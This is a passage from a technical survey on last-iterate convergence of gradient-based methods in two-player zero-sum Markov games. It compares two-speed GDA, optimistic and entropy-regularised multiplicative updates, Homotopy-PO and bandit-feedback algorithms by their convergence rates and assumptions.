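| Daskalakis and colleagues, no regulariser | simultaneous | polynomial, at least order ε^(−10.5) | a random iterate of the slow player | at least 10²¹ |
| Zeng and colleagues, shrinking τ | alternating | ε⁻³ | the last iterate of the slow player | 10⁶ |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues, one loop | alternating | ε⁻⁶ | the best iterate | 10¹² |
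| Kalogiannis and colleagues, nested | nested | ε^(−11/2) | the best iterate | 10¹¹ |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues, strongly concave payoffs | alternating or nested | log(1/ε) | the last iterate, for alternating updates | 5 |

Only the second row assumes exact gradients, which players can compute only if they know the game.

Chen and colleagues' theorem that simultaneous GDA converges linearly assumes a single PL constant on an unconstrained space, so it doesn't cover softmax policies or policies written directly as tables of probabilities.

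The proof of Zeng and colleagues nevertheless extends to simultaneous updates. As in the proof for two-sided PL, using the old x in the y-step adds at most

(Lη_x²/2)‖∇_x f_τ(x_k, y_k)‖²

to the tracking gap. The proof already absorbs a term of (3η_x/2)‖∇_x f_τ(x_k, y_k)‖², which is 3/(Lη_x) times as large. The step-size condition keeps Lη_x below 10⁻⁵ in every game, and the gap between 0.79c and 0.61c in the induction leaves ample room for the extra term. Simultaneous GDA therefore converges linearly to the regularised equilibrium under the same assumptions, with the same order in τ.

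An old gradient does no more harm to a projected ascent step than to an unconstrained one. With η_y = 1/L, the projected step raises f by at least D/(2L), the increase guaranteed by an up-to-date gradient, minus the squared gradient error divided by 2L. Simultaneous updates should therefore do little harm under proximal PL as well, but the theorems of Kalogiannis and colleagues cover only alternating and nested updates.

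Other work on last-iterate convergence uses different methods. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) attributes the guarantees for players with full information to entropy regularisation combined with optimistic updates. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) builds on the same entropy-regularised analysis to study games with many players.

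## Which gradient methods converge linearly in Markov games with equal step sizes?

Two-speed GDA converges linearly in an entropy-regularised Markov game, but one player has to move far more slowly than the other. Optimistic gradient methods let both players use the same step size η. They correct each step for the latest change in the gradient:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η[2∇_x f(x_t, y_t) − ∇_x f(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1})]
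y_{t+1} = y_t + η[2∇_y f(x_t, y_t) − ∇_y f(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1})]

Each player steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one. If the gradient changes by the same amount again, this combination equals the next gradient.

### Optimism on xy

Plain GDA spirals outwards on f = xy at every step size. The table compares it with the optimistic method for η = 0.1, starting from (1, 0). Both methods take the same first step because there is no earlier gradient to use.

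| Step | Plain GDA | Distance from origin | Optimistic GDA | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | 1.005 | (1, 0.1) | 1.005 |
| 2 | (0.99, 0.2) | 1.010 | (0.98, 0.2) | 1.000 |
| 3 | (0.97, 0.299) | 1.015 | (0.95, 0.296) | 0.995 |
| 100 | | 1.64 | | 0.61 |

By the second step, the x-gradient has risen from 0 to 0.1. The optimistic player uses 2 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.2, so x falls by 0.02 instead of 0.01. In general, each step turns the point through an angle of about η, and the optimistic correction pulls it towards the origin by about η² times its distance from there. Plain GDA's outward drift is only half as large, so the distance shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 per step. Extragradient does equally well here but computes two gradients per step.

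The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea to Popov, who proved convergence in 1980 but gave no rate. It also credits Liang and Stokes (2019) with proving a linear rate for xᵀBy when B is square and invertible and the variables are unconstrained.

### Metric subregularity

A matrix game has payoff f(x, y) = xᵀGy, where x and y are probability distributions over actions. It has no curvature, so it generally satisfies neither QG nor proximal PL with a uniform constant. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, use a different condition, saddle-point metric subregularity. In a matrix game it amounts to

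gap(z) ≥ C·dist(z) for every pair z = (x, y).

Here gap(z) is the duality gap and dist(z) is the distance to the nearest equilibrium.

Matching pennies satisfies this condition with C = 1. With u = x − ½ and v = y − ½, its payoff is ½ + 2uv and its duality gap is |u| + |v|, which is at least √(u² + v²). The maximising player's own gap does not satisfy QG uniformly, but the duality gap also includes what the minimising player could gain.

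Near an equilibrium, linear growth is also stronger than quadratic growth. At distance 0.01, metric subregularity with C = 1 guarantees a gap of at least 0.01, whereas QG with μ_Q = 1 guarantees only 0.00005. On a bounded set, linear growth implies quadratic growth. If the set has diameter D, then dist(z) ≥ dist(z)²/D, so the duality gap satisfies QG with constant 2C/D.

For other convex-concave functions, the condition uses the joint field V = (∇_x f, −∇_y f):

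max over z′ of V(z)·(z − z′)/‖z − z′‖ ≥ C·dist(z).

The left side is the largest first-order gain per unit of distance moved. Without constraints it equals ‖V(z)‖, so the condition is an error bound for the joint field. The function xy satisfies the condition with C = 1, and a μ-strongly convex-concave function satisfies it with C = μ.

Every matrix game satisfies the condition because its equilibria solve finitely many linear inequalities. A pair is an equilibrium exactly when

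(xᵀG)_b − (Gy)_a ≤ 0 for all actions a and b.

The largest violation of these linear inequalities is the duality gap, so by a classical theorem of Hoffman, a point's distance from their solutions is at most a constant times the gap. Wei and colleagues prove that the condition holds for every bilinear function on polyhedral strategy sets. The flat faces of these sets are essential, since they also construct a bilinear game on a set with a curved boundary where the optimistic method's distance to equilibrium cannot fall faster than order 1/t.

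### The linear rate in matrix games

With constraints, the method keeps a base point ẑ and a played point z, and P denotes projection onto the set:

z_t = P(ẑ_t − ηV(z_{t−1})), ẑ_{t+1} = P(ẑ_t − ηV(z_t)).

For η ≤ 1/(8L), Wei and colleagues show that

dist²(ẑ_{t+1}) ≤ dist²(ẑ_t) − ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_t‖² − (15/16)‖z_t − ẑ_t‖² + (1/16)‖ẑ_t − z_{t−1}‖².

The positive term is at most a sixteenth of what the previous step subtracted, whereas in plain GDA on xy each step adds its squared length to the squared distance. Each of the method's moves has length at least of order η times the largest first-order gain, and so at least of order ηC·dist. The squared distance therefore shrinks by a fraction of order η²C² per step, and the method needs order (L/C)²·log(1/ε) steps.

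The constant C can be arbitrarily small even when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Take matching pennies with payoffs ½ + δ/2 for a match and ½ − δ/2 otherwise. Then C = δ, and once the iterates stay away from the boundary, the game behaves like xy with step size 2ηδ. At η = 0.1, the optimistic method cuts the distance to equilibrium tenfold in about 108 steps when δ = 1 and in about 1.15 million when δ = 0.01. A larger step size would help in this game alone, but a larger game can also contain high-stakes choices that limit η.

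*Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) addresses this weakness with a smoothed analysis, which adds a small random perturbation to the payoffs and bounds the number of steps without the condition constant. In the example, a perturbation much larger than δ would usually make the stakes about as large as the perturbation.

### A slow critic for Markov games

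In a Markov game, each state s becomes a matrix game once the values v(s′) of the next states are fixed:

Q_s(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′).

The players don't know the equilibrium values, and the values of their current policies change whenever the policies do. If they knew the equilibrium values, they could solve one matrix game per state with the optimistic method.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent…*, run the optimistic update in every state and add a critic that changes the values slowly. After step t, the critic sets

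v_t(s) = (1 − α_t)v_{t−1}(s) + α_t·x_t(s)ᵀQ_s y_t(s), with α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t) and H = 2/(1 − γ).

Both players use the same η. For exact payoffs, the squared distance to equilibrium, averaged over the states, is at most of order

|S|²/(η⁴C⁴(1 − γ)⁴T)

after T steps, where C now works for the equilibrium matrix games of all states.

This bounds the last iterate of both players, but the rate is sublinear because the slow critic keeps averaging in old errors. The constants are also very large: with two states and γ = 0.9, η can be at most 2.2·10⁻⁷, so the bound is of order 10³¹/T even when C = 1.

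Against a fixed opponent, the policy of a player using the algorithm converges to a best response. The same theorem applies because a fixed opponent is equivalent to one with a single action per state.

### Entropy and multiplicative updates

Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, obtain a linear rate by adding entropy with weight τ and changing the form of the step. For the maximising player, the new policy is

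y_{t+1}(b|s) ∝ y_t(b|s)^(1−ητ) · exp(η·q_t(s, b)),

where q_t(s, b) is the expected long-run payoff of action b against a predicted opponent policy. The minimising player does the same with the sign of the payoff reversed. Each player computes its prediction with an extra update that reuses the latest payoffs, which is the optimistic part. A critic again updates the values, but with the constant rate α = ητ.

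This rule omits the softmax gradient's factor d(s)y(b|s), which made GDA slow for rare actions and rarely visited states. Cen and Chi derive the rule from natural policy gradient, which rescales the softmax gradient by the inverse of the policy's Fisher information matrix. With a single player and no regulariser, natural policy gradient needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states and actions.

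In the two-player game, with η ≤ (1 − γ)³/(32,000|S|), the distance of both players' policies from the regularised equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, has a bound that shrinks by the factor

1 − (1 − γ)ητ/4

per step. The number of steps is of order |S|/((1 − γ)⁴τ)·log(1/ε), up to logarithms. With two states, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the bound halves every 1.8·10¹⁰ steps, compared with about 7·10²⁷ in the corresponding example for the GDA theorem of Zeng and colleagues. The new theorem also needs no good starting point and no lower bound on equilibrium probabilities.

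To solve the original game to accuracy ε, the players set τ to order (1 − γ)ε. With this choice, the linear rate gives a bound of order |S|/((1 − γ)⁵ε) steps. Convergence to a solution of the original game is therefore sublinear, but the dependence on ε is much better than the ε⁻³ of two-speed GDA.

Most of the improvement comes from entropy regularisation and the multiplicative step. Cen and colleagues report that in matrix games, regularised multiplicative updates converge linearly in the last iterate even without optimism, though they need smaller steps. The damping in these updates comes from the regulariser.

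### Homotopy-PO

Song, Lee and Yang (2023), in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?*, achieve a linear rate in the original game, without a regulariser. Their algorithm, Homotopy-PO, alternates between two optimistic methods:

- The global method averages its estimates of the state values over past steps. Its average policy approaches the equilibrium set from any start, at a distance of order log T/T.
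- The local method uses the values of the current policies. It converges linearly, but only from a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium set.

The players cannot tell when they have entered this neighbourhood, because its size depends on unknown properties of the game. Homotopy-PO therefore alternates between the global and local methods on a fixed schedule. In phase k, it runs the global method for 2^k steps, then starts the local method from the resulting average policy and runs it for 4^k steps. The next phase starts from the local method's last policy.

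Early on, the local method may move away from equilibrium, but the average policies from the global method improve as its runs get longer, so from some phase onwards every local run starts inside the neighbourhood. The global method can still increase the squared distance, but by at most a fixed factor D₀ per step. In phase k, the local run lowers the logarithm of the squared distance by an amount proportional to 4^k, and the next global run raises it by at most 2^(k+1)·ln D₀, so the decrease eventually exceeds the increase. After ten phases, the global method accounts for 2,046 of about 1.4 million steps.

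The difficult part of the proof is the local rate. A Markov game lacks convex-concave structure and can have points arbitrarily close to equilibrium where the policy gradients lead away from it. Errors in the matrices Q_s are of the same order as the distance to equilibrium, while an optimistic step makes progress only of the order of the squared distance, so the errors could outweigh the progress near equilibrium.

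Song and colleagues solve this problem by weighting the states. Neither player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so a suitable weighted sum of the first-order gains over all states is never negative, even when the gain in one state is negative. The weights are visitation frequencies, which depend on the current policies. Near equilibrium the steps are short and the weights barely change, so the argument for matrix games works again. The argument also uses metric subregularity for Markov games, which means that the duality gap in every state is at least c₊ times the distance from equilibrium in that state, where c₊ is the smallest such constant among the equilibrium matrix games.

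The final theorem bounds the squared distance by

(16|S|²/(1 − γ))·(1 − cη²)^(t − t₀),

where c is proportional to c₊² and the delay t₀ does not depend on the target accuracy. The delay can be very long. With two states, two actions per player, γ = 0.9 and the largest permitted step sizes, t₀ is about 3·10²⁶ times a further factor that grows as c₊ shrinks.

In experiments on random games with ten states, ten actions per player and γ = 0.99, Song and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 for both methods and observed linear convergence in every game. The theorem would allow the local method a step size of only about 5·10⁻⁹ in these games. Their paper left open whether the local method alone converges from every starting point.

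### Sampled rewards

The linear rates above assume exact payoffs. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward, along one continuous run of the game. The paper's algorithm has a duality gap of order

(A + B)(h + 1)^(1/4)/((1 − γ)^(9/4)·t^(1/4))

after t steps, up to logarithms, where A and B are the numbers of actions. With high probability, the bound holds for the policies in use at every step. It assumes that, under every pair of policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most h. The players don't need to know h.

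Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes order ε⁻⁴ steps, while the previous algorithm for the same feedback needed slightly more than ε⁻⁹. The new algorithm is faster because it separates two tasks that the earlier one combined. It estimates the value of each state with a fast moving average, but keeps the values that define the matrix games fixed until it has a new sample from every state, so each policy updates at least once before its target moves. A logarithmic penalty keeps action probabilities away from zero, where estimates of an action's payoff would become very noisy. The penalty's weight falls more slowly when the value estimates lag behind.

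### Many players

With more than two players, fast convergence needs special structure. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* assumes that each player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs against its neighbours in a network, and that the players' payoffs add up to zero. It also assumes that at most one randomly drawn player influences the next state at each step, and that this player is a neighbour of everyone else.

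With symmetric updates, the last iterate of the optimistic entropy-regularised method reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium in order N²H³ log A/ε steps, up to further logarithmic factors, for N players, A actions each and H rounds. The theorem assumes that every player knows the rewards and transition probabilities and sees the other players' current policies. Cen and colleagues obtain the same dependence on H and ε for two players. *Near-Optimal Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov games* (2023) had already studied last-iterate convergence with pairwise payoffs.

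The restriction to finitely many rounds matters because finding a stationary equilibrium in the discounted infinite game is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

### Comparison with two-speed GDA

The table gives the order in ε for solving the original two-player game, without logarithms except in the row for Homotopy-PO.

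| Method | Order | Guarantee covers | Game-specific constant | What each player uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed GDA with entropy (Zeng and colleagues) | ε⁻³ | the slow player | smallest equilibrium probability | exact gradient of the regularised value |
| Optimistic GDA with a slow critic (Wei and colleagues, 2021) | ε⁻² | both players | C | payoff of each of its actions, exact or estimated |
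| Optimistic multiplicative updates with entropy (Cen and colleagues) | ε⁻¹ | both players | none | payoff of each of its actions, opponent's entropy |
| Homotopy-PO (Song and colleagues) | log(1/ε), after a delay | both players | c₊ | its own rewards and transitions against the current opponent |
| *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* | ε⁻⁴ samples | both players | h | its own rewards and the states |

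Equal step sizes remove the need to choose which player moves slowly. Cen and colleagues point out that a faster opponent can exploit a slow player during learning. However, their method requires each player to tell the other the entropy of its current policy. GDA with the same regulariser also needs this information, since the opponent's entropy is part of the value of every future state.

A method with a linear rate can be slower than one without. In matching pennies with stakes δ, no pair of strategies has a gap above δ. The optimistic method needs order 1/δ² steps per decimal digit of accuracy, so a regularised method whose step count grows like 1/ε is faster until the target gap ε falls below about δ². Homotopy-PO's advantage therefore appears only at high accuracy, and a smaller c₊ raises the accuracy required.

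None of these theorems covers function approximation, in which a neural network represents the policy or the values. They all assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and the methods update all states independently. A network shares parameters across states, so a change in one state alters the others. Cen and colleagues leave the extension to function approximation to future work. GDA runs on network parameters without modification, and the general PL theorems apply whenever the resulting function satisfies their assumptions, but the two-speed guarantees for Markov games also cover only tables.
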